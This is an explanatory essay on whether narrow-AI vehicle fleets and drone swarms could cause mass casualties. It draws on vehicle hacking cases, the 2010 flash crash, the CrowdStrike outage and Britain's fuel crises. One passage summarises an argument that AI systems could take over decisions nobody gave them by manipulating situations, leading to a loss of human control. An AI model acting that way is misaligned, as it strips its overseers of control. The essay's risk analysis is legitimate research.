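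Stopping protects people only against faults that the car can detect. A car that loses its connection or is uncertain about a dark traffic signal can stop, but one that mistakes a closed lane for an open one will keep driving. Undetected faults are therefore more worrying as a possible cause of catastrophe, although the mass stoppages got more attention. So far their triggers have been local, such as a bus or a line of cones, and only a few cars have encountered one at the same time. A fault triggered across the whole fleet at once, for example by a particular date or a bad map file sent to every car, could cause thousands of moving cars to make the same error simultaneously. Nothing like that has happened, and testing should catch most faults that appear in all conditions, but the school-bus and freeway cases show that serious errors can get through.

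### What good crash averages leave out

At the hearing about the power cut, Waymo's representatives told San Francisco's supervisors that its cars had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death in the city than human drivers would have had. The company had good reason to be proud of that record, but the supervisors also had good reason to be angry about the blocked fire engines. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that also found fewer serious crashes alongside new difficulties for emergency services.

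A peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 supports the company's claim. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. The driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. Although Waymo's own staff did the study, outsiders can check much of it using the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government. The company's later figures, for more than 170 million miles, are similar.

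These results are strong evidence about everyday crashes, because each trip is close to a separate test, but weak evidence about faults that strike the whole fleet together. Thousands of cars driving on the same day with the same software count as roughly one test for such a fault, however many miles they cover. Waymo opened its driverless service to the general public in October 2020, so it has about six years of experience, most of it with a small fleet. Six years without a deadly fleet-wide fault would rule out, at 95% confidence, only faults that happen more than once every two years on average, because a fault at that rate would still have a 5% chance of never occurring in that time.

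If a million robotaxis each drove as many miles a month as Waymo's averaged in February, they would cover about 69 billion miles a year. At the US rate of about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, about 830 people would die if humans drove that distance. Robotaxis that prevented 85% of those deaths would save about 700 lives a year. A shared fault that killed 7,000 people once every ten years on average would cancel that benefit. But there would be a 55% chance that it did not occur in the first six years, and the fleet's crash statistics would look excellent throughout that time.

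The 7,000 deaths are invented, and no evidence suggests that such a fault is likely. The estimate of 700 lives a year is also uncertain, but it is based on measured crash rates. A city that kept robotaxis out for fear of a rare disaster would have to take into account the people who died in ordinary crashes in the meantime. A low average crash rate is a reason to allow the cars, but we can't predict from it how a fleet will behave in a rare, severe failure.

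### What security breaches have achieved

No robotaxi operator is known to have lost control of its fleet to an intruder, so the evidence on such breaches comes from other vehicles. In July 2015, security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek took control of a Jeep through the mobile network while a journalist from *Wired*, who had agreed to the test, drove it near St. Louis. They made it lose power on a highway and later disabled its brakes in a parking lot. They estimated that up to 471,000 vehicles had the same weakness. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million. The mobile network operator blocked the route they had used within days, but owners had to install the repair from a USB stick or take the car to a dealer.

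Consumer Watchdog estimated 3,000 deaths by assuming that an attacker could get into 80% of three million cars without anyone noticing. The Jeep case makes part of that assumption more believable, because it showed that more than a million vehicles could share a serious flaw, but it doesn't support the rest. Miller and Valasek demonstrated control of one car at a time after long preparation, and nobody has shown that an attacker could disable the brakes of many cars at once.

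More recent flaws have been in the manufacturers' servers instead of the cars. In 2024 a group of researchers that included Sam Curry found a weakness in a Kia website that would have let them locate, unlock and start millions of cars. Later that year Curry and Shubham Shah found a similar weakness in a Subaru system meant for employees. It exposed cars in the United States, Canada and Japan, including a year of their past locations. Subaru fixed its flaw within a day and Kia within about two months, and no one is known to have used either for a crime. An attacker using a server flaw doesn't need a separate attack for each model of car, but the company can also fix the flaw without changing anything in the cars.

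Neither flaw gave access to steering or brakes. The systems that unlock a human-driven car from a phone do not need to control how it drives, but a robotaxi company's servers tell its cars where to go, and the company can replace the software that drives them. An intruder in the dispatch service could send a car to the wrong place but might still be unable to make it hit anyone, because the onboard software would keep avoiding people. To change how the cars drive, an intruder would probably need control of the channel that delivers software updates.

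Attackers can still jam part of a city by misusing a fleet's dispatch system. On 1 September 2022, attackers placed false orders with Yandex Taxi, a Russian ride-hailing service, and dozens of human drivers converged on one part of Moscow. Yandex said that the drivers lost up to about 40 minutes in the jam. The drivers could see that something was wrong and leave, but a robotaxi would have kept waiting for a passenger until the company or its software noticed the pattern.

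A manufacturer's remote access to its vehicles can also be a risk. In 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested two electric buses, one from the Chinese company Yutong and one from the Dutch company VDL, in an underground mine, which blocked outside signals. Ruter found that Yutong could reach its bus over the mobile network to update software and check for faults, and that this access extended to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could therefore stop the bus or make it unusable. It could not drive the bus remotely, and Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused its access. The VDL bus could not receive remote updates, so it did not have this weakness, but its software could not be fixed as quickly.

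Ruter found that Yutong might be able to stop its buses remotely. If the report about the Baidu engineer is right, Baidu stopped its own fleet in Wuhan by mistake. Together, these cases make it fairly credible that an intruder or an insider could stop a large fleet. They are much weaker evidence that someone could turn thousands of cars into weapons.

### How governments have responded

Governments had begun to regulate vehicle security before robotaxis were common. Countries adopted two United Nations regulations on it in 2020. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to look for security risks throughout a vehicle's life, watch for attacks and respond to them. Regulation 156 requires them to protect software updates against tampering, know which vehicles an update will affect and keep a vehicle safe if an update fails. Both have applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024.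 China introduced mandatory standards on the same two subjects in January 2026. The United States does not take part in the UN system for approving vehicles, so its manufacturers have to follow these rules only for cars they sell elsewhere.

The main American measure is a rule the Commerce Department completed in January 2025, which bans passenger vehicles with connectivity or automated-driving software from companies linked to China or Russia. The software ban starts with model year 2027, and a ban on the hardware that connects cars to outside networks starts with model year 2030. The rule would make it harder for a hostile government to order a manufacturer to stop cars in the United States. It would not have prevented the flaws at Kia or Subaru, which are South Korean and Japanese, and it doesn't cover heavy vehicles such as the buses that Ruter tested.

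After the Wuhan stoppage, Chinese officials paused new permits, which kept companies from adding robotaxis or entering new cities, and told local governments to review their safety monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. That account came from unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage, Bloomberg News reports* that it could not confirm the pause. Permits had resumed by late July, according to San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. A mandatory standard, whose drafters finished their work in June, may bring a more lasting change. It would require a car's own software to handle a poor connection or a failure of remote assistance, according to the 凤凰网 article on the stoppage. If a lost connection did cause the Wuhan stoppage,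 this requirement is the right fix. It would do less against an engineer's mistaken command, which reached the cars over a working connection.

California's rules, adopted in April 2026, concentrate on emergencies. Operators must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds, whereas one dispatcher waited 53 minutes during the power cut. Local officials can close an area to robotaxis, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also report immobilised cars, which should make it harder to keep such figures private, as Waymo at first tried to do after the power cut. The DMV can limit a fleet's size and where and in what weather it drives.

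The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, three days before dozens of cars got stuck after the fireworks. An order to leave an area does little to help a car that has an empty battery or is surrounded by traffic, and it can't reach a car that has lost its connection. It works best if officials give it before the roads fill up. Such orders are also another way to move many cars at once, so companies will have to verify that each one comes from the city.

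## Evidence from trading programs, software updates and armed drones

Other narrow automated systems have done much more harm than any robotaxi fleet. In 2010 trading programs drove down the American stock market within minutes, and in 2024 one faulty file crashed millions of computers. Armed drones routinely kill people in the war in Ukraine. None of these systems closely resembles a car fleet, but they give some idea of what makes a failure grow.

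### How programs drove prices down in 2010

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them in the next fifteen. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) points out that no news could explain such a fall.

The official account is a joint report by staff of the SEC, which regulates the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). According to the report, investors were already nervous about Greek government debt, and some share prices were swinging unusually by 1 p.m. *The Flash Crash*, a study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the report's account of what happened next.

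At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500 share index, so selling them protects an investor against a fall in the market. The company's program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of the price or how quickly this completed the order.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell very quickly. These firms avoid holding much for long, so they soon resold the contracts, often to each other. In one 14-second period, according to the joint report, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This resale raised the trading volume, which alone set the selling program's pace.

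For example, after a minute in which 50,000 contracts changed hands, the program would aim to sell 4,500. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume reached 100,000, it would aim to sell 9,000, even though no new investor wanted to buy. This feedback alone would keep accelerating the selling only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 trades in the following minute (1 divided by 0.09). But even with fewer trades, the feedback made the program sell faster than real demand justified.

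Other traders spread the fall to the stock market. When E-minis became cheaper than the shares they represent, these traders bought E-minis and sold the shares, which pushed share prices down too.

By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the short-term traders together never held more than 6,000. Longer-term investors therefore had to buy most of the rest, but too few were willing to at the current price. At 2:45:28, buy orders remained for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

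At that moment an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to act when a chain of orders threatened to move the price more than six index points at once. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but could not trade, and the market reopened with an auction. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, argued that the pause gave buyers time to return. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and according to Aldrich and colleagues, the E-mini was back at its earlier level by 2:55 p.m.

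The pause applied to only one market. Between 2:40 and 3 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% above or below where they had started. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. The exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades, but a vehicle collision cannot be reversed.

### The dispute over causes

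In 2015 the US government blamed the crash partly on Navinder Sarao, a London trader. Sarao practised "spoofing", placing large orders and cancelling them before anyone can accept, so that other traders misjudge supply and demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), Sarao admitted using a spoofing program for more than four hours that day. Its orders made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders in the market. It cancelled them at 2:40 p.m. New York time, shortly before the steepest part of the fall.

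Aldrich and colleagues think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. His spoof orders were well away from the current price, and imbalances among such orders had almost no effect on later prices. Sarao admitted to contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, but his admission leaves open whether the crash would have happened anyway. Aldrich and colleagues found that the large sale and the unsettled market were enough to explain it.

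*The Flash Crash*, by Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, offers suggestive evidence for another contributing cause, a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in separate markets aligned. Traders do this by buying where the price is lower and selling where it is higher. According to an account of the study in INSEAD Knowledge, the stocks for which this stopped working first were also the first to crash. The links that had carried the fall from one market to another may therefore also have limited it by bringing in buyers from elsewhere.

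Even the effect of the pause is uncertain. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of some trades were arriving later and later during the fall, so traders were seeing old prices. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. This happened just after the pause, so either event could have brought buyers back, or the pause may have made the correction possible. People saw the recovery at once but still disagreed about its cause years later, as they did with the pricing programs that learned to keep prices high.

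The most useful finding for a car fleet is that the high-frequency programs did not behave unusually during the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found the same relationship between price changes and these traders' holdings as on the three days before. A test of any one program on an ordinary day would probably have shown nothing wrong. In a simulation by Aldrich and colleagues, the chance of another crash depended on the ratio of fast traders to slower investors who trade for other reasons. Human drivers may similarly dampen a bad pattern among identical cars, so a fleet that seems stable at 2% of traffic could become unstable at 50%.

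But cars interact much more slowly than trading programs, which gives people more time to notice a problem. A pause is riskier for cars, though, since a trader can wait five seconds without harm but a car can't safely stop on a freeway.

### One faulty file and 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike sells security software and regularly sends that software files describing new kinds of attack. On 19 July 2024, one of these files crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The computers failed together because they had all received the same file, not because of any infection or communication between them.

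CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a mismatch between the file's format, which had 21 fields, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch dated from February but had done no harm, because earlier files allowed any value in the last field and the software never looked up a 21st value. The July file required a specific value there, so the software tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

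CrowdStrike had an automatic checker for such files, but the checker was also built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values, so it passed the file. A robotaxi company could make the same mistake by testing its cars in a simulator that used the same incorrect map as the cars. Every simulated drive would go well, and running more of them would not reveal the map's errors.

The company also sent the file without a staged rollout, in which a small group of machines receives an update first. CrowdStrike treated these files as configuration data and tested them less extensively than software. It has since begun releasing them in stages too. Robotaxi companies also send their cars data that is not driving software, such as maps and weather limits. If a company released software gradually but sent a new map to every car at once, an error in the map could still affect the whole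 fleet.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet loaded it but did little for those that had. The security software starts before most of Windows, so an affected computer could crash again before it downloaded the correction. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) reports that some users solved this by restarting their computers repeatedly. On many others, someone had to start the machine in a restricted mode and delete the file by hand, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. At 15 minutes each, fixing all 8.5 million computers by hand would have taken more than two million hours. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again by 29 July.

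Less than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but many of them belonged to organisations that provide essential services. The outage grounded flights and interrupted critical hospital care, according to *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a review by the GAO, the US government's auditor. The Congressional Research Service's *The July 19th Global IT Outages* adds that some emergency call centres could not function and that banks could not process trades. Most airlines recovered over the weekend, but Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights and was still having serious trouble the following week. The harm therefore varied widely, depending on how well each organisation could work without its computers.

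### A faulty update to a car

A bad update could be more dangerous in a car, because the car may be moving when the fault appears. In October 2025, Jeep sent an update to some of its hybrid cars, and Ars Technica reported that owners lost power while driving. The fault did not always appear right after installation, so a car could start normally and then fail on a highway. Jeep withdrew the update. The drivers could still steer to the roadside, but an empty robotaxi would have to steer itself there using whatever computers still worked.

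Waymo says its cars have a second computer that can bring them to a safe stop if the main one fails. Most office computers have nothing comparable, so the CrowdStrike case may make a fleet look more fragile than it is. But the backup would be much less useful if the same faulty update reached both computers.

A robotaxi company also has an advantage in organising repairs. CrowdStrike's customers had to find and fix their own machines, whereas a fleet operator owns its cars and normally knows where they are. If 100 technicians each restored two cars an hour, Waymo's 4,488 cars would take about 22 hours. A million cars would take them almost seven months of continuous work. A larger fleet could recover as quickly only if the number of technicians grew with it, and companies run driverless cars partly to employ fewer people per car.

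### Armed drones as weapons of mass destruction

Armed drones are designed to hurt people, unlike the machines involved in the stock market crash and the CrowdStrike outage, and they don't need general intelligence to do it. In 2017 a campaign video called *Slaughterbots* showed small fictional drones that recognised people and killed them with explosives. Stuart Russell, who worked on the video, has long argued that such weapons would be dangerous because an attacker could easily increase their number. Someone could buy and launch a million drones that select their own targets without having to feed, train and motivate a million soldiers.

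The analyst Zachary Kallenborn argues that fully autonomous armed swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction, partly because they would be bad at distinguishing civilians from soldiers. Turchin and Denkenberger also think that cheap manufacture and precise targeting could turn drone swarms into such weapons. They see fewer barriers to escalation with drones than with nuclear weapons, since an attacker could use drones anonymously or make another country look responsible. A race to build swarms might then end in an accidental war. They also consider a simpler accident, in which a mistaken command causes a large robotic army to attack people.

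Turchin and Denkenberger examined the most extreme outcome in a separate paper, *Could Slaughterbots Wipe Out Humanity?* (2018). They identified four conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk: general AI arrives late compared with progress in narrow AI and manufacturing, drones cost less than a dollar each, defences lag behind, and countries build swarms as strategic weapons for killing civilians. They concluded that drones alone were unlikely to threaten human existence but could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

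The condition about price can be checked against the small attack drones used in Ukraine, which cost roughly $500 each. If one in ten killed someone, which is only an assumption, killing eight billion people would take 80 billion drones and $40 trillion, about a third of the world's annual economic output. At a dollar each, the drones would cost $80 billion, less than many countries spend on their armed forces over a few years.

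Cost is a much smaller obstacle to a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. If a drone cost $500 and it took ten to kill one person, killing three million people would take 30 million drones and cost $15 billion. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025. A large state could therefore afford enough drones for a catastrophe, and its main difficulties would be delivering them and getting them past defences.

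Small battery-powered drones usually fly no more than a few tens of kilometres. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that a larger vehicle could carry them, or that they could recharge from the sun between short flights. Ukraine used the first method in June 2025, when it hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to air bases deep inside Russia and attacked the bombers there. But an attack with 30 million drones would need more than 250,000 times as many, and preparations on that scale would be very hard to hide.

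The main objection about defences came from the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who argued in a 2017 reply to the video that governments already had ways to stop small drones, that nets and other simple barriers would help, and that states had little reason to mass-produce such weapons for killing civilians. People can also go indoors, since a charge small enough for a tiny drone won't break through a solid wall. These are good reasons to expect far fewer deaths than one for every ten drones once a population has been warned. Defences would help less in a surprise attack, because a city cannot put nets over every street in advance.

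In the war in Ukraine, United Nations monitors counted 395 civilians killed by short-range drones between February 2022 and April 2025, when both sides used enormous numbers of them. This suggests that millions of cheap drones do not automatically kill millions of people. However, operators mostly aimed at soldiers and vehicles, so the count does not show how many people a swarm sent against civilians would kill.

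### How autonomous the drones are

Human pilots have steered most small attack drones in Ukraine by video. Jamming can break the radio link, so engineers have added software that follows a target after the pilot has selected it. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Bondar found partial but not full autonomy on the battlefield.

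Swarms were still small in September 2025, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer in more than 100 operations, typically with three drones. The drones coordinated when each would strike, but a person authorised the attack. Battlefield software changes within months, so drones in late 2026 are probably more autonomous than these reports suggest. Both armies have a strong reason to make them more autonomous, because a drone that doesn't need a link to its operator can keep operating when that link is jammed.

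The enormous difference between three coordinated drones and 30 million is not mainly one of intelligence. A drone that could reliably recognise people and fly without a pilot would still be a narrow system. Of the systems compared here, armed drones are therefore the most plausible way for better narrow AI to lead to millions of deaths, although people would have to build and launch them for that purpose.

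### How a car fleet compares

The figures for cars are for current fleets, except that the row on lethality also includes the deliberately high estimate for a hijacking.

| | Trading programs, 2010 | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Armed drones | Car fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of interaction | Less than a second | Computers did not interact; all received one file | Probably seconds within a swarm | Seconds between cars; hours for a jam to spread |
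| Lethality of each unit | None directly | None directly | High by design, but many miss | Low in normal use; up to two deaths per car assumed in a hijacking |
| Number of units | More than 15,000 trading accounts, 16 of them high-frequency | 8.5 million | Millions built each year, but few coordinate | 4,488 at Waymo |
| Ability to halt | Automatic five-second pause in one market | File withdrawn after 78 minutes; no help to most crashed machines | Attackers may be unable or unwilling; defenders must block or destroy them | Operator can order a stop if cars still respond |
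| Time to recover | Minutes | About ten days for 99% | Deaths are permanent; no large swarm attack to measure | Hours in San Francisco; months for service in Wuhan |

The objection about range would not apply to a hijacked fleet, because its cars would already be in the target city. In most other respects cars would make worse weapons than drones, and each costs many times as much, so attackers might hijack a fleet but would not buy one for this purpose.

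The trading pause and the CrowdStrike outage also suggest that a fleet would be safer with a limit on how many cars can receive a new file or command within a given time. If CrowdStrike's file had gone to 1% of the 8.5 million affected computers at the start of each hour, only 2%, or about 170,000, would have received it before the company withdrew it. For Waymo's present fleet, 2% would be about 90 cars. The limit would have to work separately from the update system, or an intruder could switch it off. At 1% an hour, an urgent repair would also take about four days to reach every car. A company would have to exempt emergency orders to stop, so the limit would not protect against a forged stop order.

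## Whether dependence on automated transport could turn a stoppage into a catastrophe

If an urgent repair took four days to reach every car in a robotaxi fleet, most passengers would find another way to travel. Four days without trucks would be much more serious, because shops, hospitals and petrol stations keep little in stock. Trucks carry over 80% of American freight, according to *When Trucks Stop, America Stops* (2019), a paper from the American Trucking Associations, the industry's lobby group. If driverless trucks took over most of that work, shortages caused by a long stoppage could kill people even if the trucks had an excellent safety record. The shortages would be much the same whether a bug, a hacker or a regulator had stopped the trucks.

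### How a society comes to depend on a fleet

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* opens with the example of driving. Human control of a car may soon become rare because it is a disadvantage, and the same could happen wherever people now use their judgement. As machines become better, cheaper or faster at making decisions, people will hand more decisions to them. AI systems will also be able to take over decisions that nobody gave them, by manipulating situations. People will then lose control of the future, which will turn out badly by human standards.

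AI Impacts' main counterargument is that people don't generally seem to lose power by owning software far more capable than they are, even when it makes many decisions for them. This is a good reply for a fleet run by narrow AI, because a program that plans routes better than any person still leaves its owner to decide where the freight goes. But a society can become dependent on a fleet without losing control of it. Once machines do the driving, a company stops employing drivers. It may then have full control of its trucks but no other way to move goods when they break down.

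*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two paths to an existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" path, a superintelligent system causes the disaster abruptly. On the "accumulative" path, many smaller disruptions wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. In the paper's imagined 2040, AI has already damaged public trust, eliminated jobs and made markets unstable when a cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Economies crash, riots break out and regional conflicts grow into wars. The scenario concerns power grids, markets and household devices, but it can be adapted to automated trucks. The gradual loss of other ways to move goods would weaken society, and a long stoppage of the trucks would be the shock.

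Dependence on frequent deliveries has already grown gradually without AI. British manufacturers, wholesalers and retailers turned over their stock 7.2 times a year in 1986 and 10.5 times in 2001, according to *Em running*, a 2004 article in the trucking magazine Commercial Motor. The average item therefore spent about 35 days in stock instead of 51, and firms avoided holding an extra £50 billion of goods. Each firm had a sensible reason for cutting its stocks, but together the cuts left the country less able to cope when deliveries stopped.

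Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is connected closely enough for a local failure to become global, as COVID-19 did. The pandemic is a mixed example, because supply chains failed around the world but most recovered. The connections that spread a shortage can also bring help, such as trucks and drivers from a neighbouring country, unless the same fault has stopped the neighbour's trucks too.

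Dependence could also make other disasters worse. The philosopher Toby Ord calls something a risk factor if it makes an existential catastrophe more likely or weakens the response to one, even if it may not threaten humanity by itself. War between great powers is the usual example. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) argues that present AI is already a risk factor, mainly because it spreads misinformation and changes the balance of power between states, companies and citizens.

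Parts of Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's argument apply to automated transport, though they do not discuss vehicles. They describe how Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site in 2021 during a dispute over a proposed law. A company that delivered a fifth of a country's food could make a much stronger threat. A government that could stop a rival's trucks would give that rival another reason to fear it, and a stoppage during a pandemic would delay vaccines as well as food. These effects are plausible, but nobody has estimated their size. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call comparisons between their risk factors speculative, so their framework can't show how much dependence on a fleet would raise the risk of extinction.

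### How Britain ran out of petrol

No country has yet depended on driverless trucks, but several have had their road freight interrupted. The best-documented case began on 7 September 2000, when about 200 farmers and truck operators met at a livestock market in North Wales to discuss the price of fuel. They voted to blockade the Stanlow oil refinery in Cheshire and went there that night. Doherty, Paterson and colleagues found in *Explaining the Fuel Protests* that the protesters physically blocked few roads, and only briefly. At Stanlow they moved their vehicles after six hours. Deliveries stopped mainly because tanker drivers were unwilling to cross the picket lines, partly out of fear.

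According to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report*, panic buying spread across Britain on 9 September. By 12 September, protesters had blocked six of the country's eight refineries, and more than half the petrol stations had shut. Stations had relied on frequent deliveries, up to three a day at the busiest, instead of large reserves.

Other services failed because they needed fuel or staff who drove to work. According to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report cont'd*, 29% of private motorists had to stop driving, and several London bus companies cut their services, partly because their drivers couldn't get to work. Hospitals cancelled routine operations, and on 13 September the government put the National Health Service on its highest alert. Public Finance's *Crisis for fuel-starved services* (2000) reported that most ambulance services were answering only emergency calls, and according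 to one press account, ambulances in Surrey could not answer even those while they waited for fuel. A spokesman for two Shropshire hospitals told The Independent that their oxygen would run out by the following Monday.

By 13 September, some food shops also had no bread or milk, and a number of supermarkets were rationing purchases. Deliveries were failing while customers bought much more than usual, with food sales at one grocery chain up 300%. The Royal Mail suspended guaranteed next-day delivery. Factories kept running longer, but car makers were within a week of shutting down, according to Continuity Forum's *Fuel Crisis Report final and conclusion*.

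The Stanlow protesters went home on 14 September. The first deliveries reached some stations the next day, but about 90% of stations were empty, and motorists heard they might wait another two weeks for petrol. Normal hospital services took several more days to resume. Recovery from a week of disruption therefore took perhaps two or three weeks, even though the refineries, tankers and drivers were unharmed. Continuity Forum put the cost at more than £1 billion and reported no deaths.

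Petrol stations ran dry again in September 2021, this time without a blockade. NHS England noted that Britain had enough fuel but that a shortage of tanker drivers had disrupted deliveries. The problem began on 23 September. News of the driver shortage led people to fill their tanks, and by that weekend many stations had run out. Soldiers began driving tankers in early October, and by 22 October stations held more fuel than at any time since May. Evidently, losing a small part of delivery capacity can cause a national shortage if people expect one. Driverless tankers might well have prevented this crisis, since the country was short of drivers.

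### A stoppage of days and a stoppage of weeks

Many trucks kept running in both crises. Alan McKinnon, then a logistics professor at Heriot-Watt University, estimated for Commercial Motor what would happen if every British truck over 3.5 tonnes stopped at midnight without warning, while vans, cars and buses kept running. He left out panic buying, so real shortages would come sooner than he estimated.

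| What fails or runs out | Time after trucks stop |
|---|---|
| Most post; parts at many car factories | Within a day |
| Clean hospital laundry and hospital meals | Within a day |
| Bread | One to two days |
| Space to store milk on farms | Two to three days |
| Most types of fuel at petrol stations | Three to four days |
| Hospital consumables, such as dressings | About a week |
| Hospital medicines | More than a week |

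McKinnon (2011), in *Life without Trucks*, concluded that a country's economy would collapse within a few days if all its trucks stopped. After five days, shops would have sold out of most groceries and half the country's cars would have no fuel. The National Academies' *Methodologies to Estimate the Economic Impacts of Disruptions to the Goods Movement* concluded that a freight disruption of up to a week would have minimal economic effects overall, but it allowed for goods to switch to another form of transport. In the country McKinnon studied, few warehouses and no shops had a rail link. A fault shared by all the vehicles in a dominant fleet would be closer to McKinnon's scenario. But a magazine for truck operators commissioned the original study to show how important the operators were, and no real stoppage has been complete enough to test its conclusions.

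A stoppage of a few days would leave most people hungry, stranded or out of work at worst. Some patients would die because treatment came too late, but even in a large country, this would probably become a mass-casualty event only if hospitals failed on a wide scale. A stoppage that outlasted stocks of essential supplies would be more dangerous. Trimble, which is not a neutral source because it sells technology to trucking companies, warns that American hospitals would use up their oxygen within a week and that clean water would start to run short after two to four weeks, because treatment plants need regular deliveries of chemicals. A city without safe water could have epidemics, and people who depend on insulin or dialysis would be in danger early on.

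Even then, a country could keep people alive with far fewer trucks than it normally uses. British trucks carried about 4.5 million tonnes a day in 2004. A person can get about 2,100 calories a day from 0.6 kilograms of grain, so basic food for 60 million people would weigh 36,000 tonnes a day, less than 1% of the usual freight. That is 1,800 loads of 20 tonnes. If adding fuel, medicine, water-treatment chemicals and a better diet required five times as many loads, the total would be 9,000 a day. Britain had around 430,000 trucks, so about 2% of them could do this with one load each.

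These figures are only a rough guide to survival. Among other things, they leave out that food has to be in the country before anyone can deliver it, that fuel has to go in tankers, and that many small trucks can't carry 20 tonnes. Officials would also have to find the right trucks and protect them from desperate people. But for hunger to kill millions, nearly all the trucks would have to stay out of use for weeks and the emergency effort would have to fail. That is most believable in a disaster like the one Kasirzadeh describes, where a power failure also stops refrigeration, communications and water pumps. The fleet would then be one cause among several, and perhaps not the main one.

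### How many driverless trucks it would take

Driverless trucks are still very rare on public roads. Aurora began carrying freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025 and planned to have hundreds of such trucks by the end of 2026. If American companies together run 1,000, which is probably too high, that is one in 3,000 of the country's roughly three million tractor-trailers. Even if each did three times the work of a truck whose driver has to sleep, they would carry about 0.1% of tractor-trailer freight. If they all stopped tonight, some deliveries would be late, but there would be little other effect.

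How large that share would have to become depends on what the trucks carry. The 2000 protests caused a national crisis by stopping fuel tankers, a very small part of Britain's truck fleet. Commercial Motor's figures allow a rough estimate of their number. If 25 million cars each burned 4.1 litres a day, they needed about 102 million litres, or 3,700 tanker loads of 28,000 litres. At three loads a day each, about 1,200 tankers could supply all the cars, which is 0.3% of the country's trucks. Supermarket deliveries made up about 4% of truck traffic. If a single driverless fleet had taken over one essential kind of delivery, its stoppage could therefore cause a crisis like that of 2000, even if it carried a very small share of all freight.

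The threshold is much higher if driverless trucks are spread evenly across all kinds of freight. Suppose a share *s* of truck capacity stops and the remaining trucks can do 25% more work than usual, for example because two drivers take turns. They can replace everything that was lost as long as

1.25 × (1 − *s*) ≥ 1,

so *s* can be up to 20%. Above that some goods have to wait, but a country could delay building materials or furniture for weeks before it went short of food. On these assumptions, a stoppage would begin to resemble the British crisis somewhere above a fifth of freight, and sooner if people started to hoard.

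Public figures on total freight could therefore look reassuring long after one critical service had come to depend on automated transport. Kasirzadeh wants regulators to watch for such thresholds as risks build up. For transport, they could use ordinary statistics, such as the share of fuel and hospital deliveries that one company's software handles, the days of stock in each region, and the number of people still licensed to drive a truck.

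### Slow adoption, rival companies and human drivers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI spreads slowly in fields where mistakes can kill, because regulation is strict and organisations are slow to change. Self-driving cars fit this pattern well. In 2009 Google started the project that became Waymo, and 17 years later Waymo has fewer than 5,000 cars. If self-driving trucks spread as slowly, governments will have years to notice a growing dependence on them.

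But growth may not stay slow. Waymo's fleet has grown by about 80% in less than a year, and at 80% a year it would pass a million cars in a little over nine years. This extrapolation may not hold, because building that many cars and getting permission to run them would be hard. The more serious weakness is that the rules mostly concern whether a vehicle drives safely. A regulator could correctly approve every truck without anyone checking how the country would get food if they all stopped. Britain's stocks shrank over 15 years, which gave the government plenty of time to notice, but the protests still took it by surprise. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make society more resilient, which for transport would presumably include keeping other ways to deliver essential goods.

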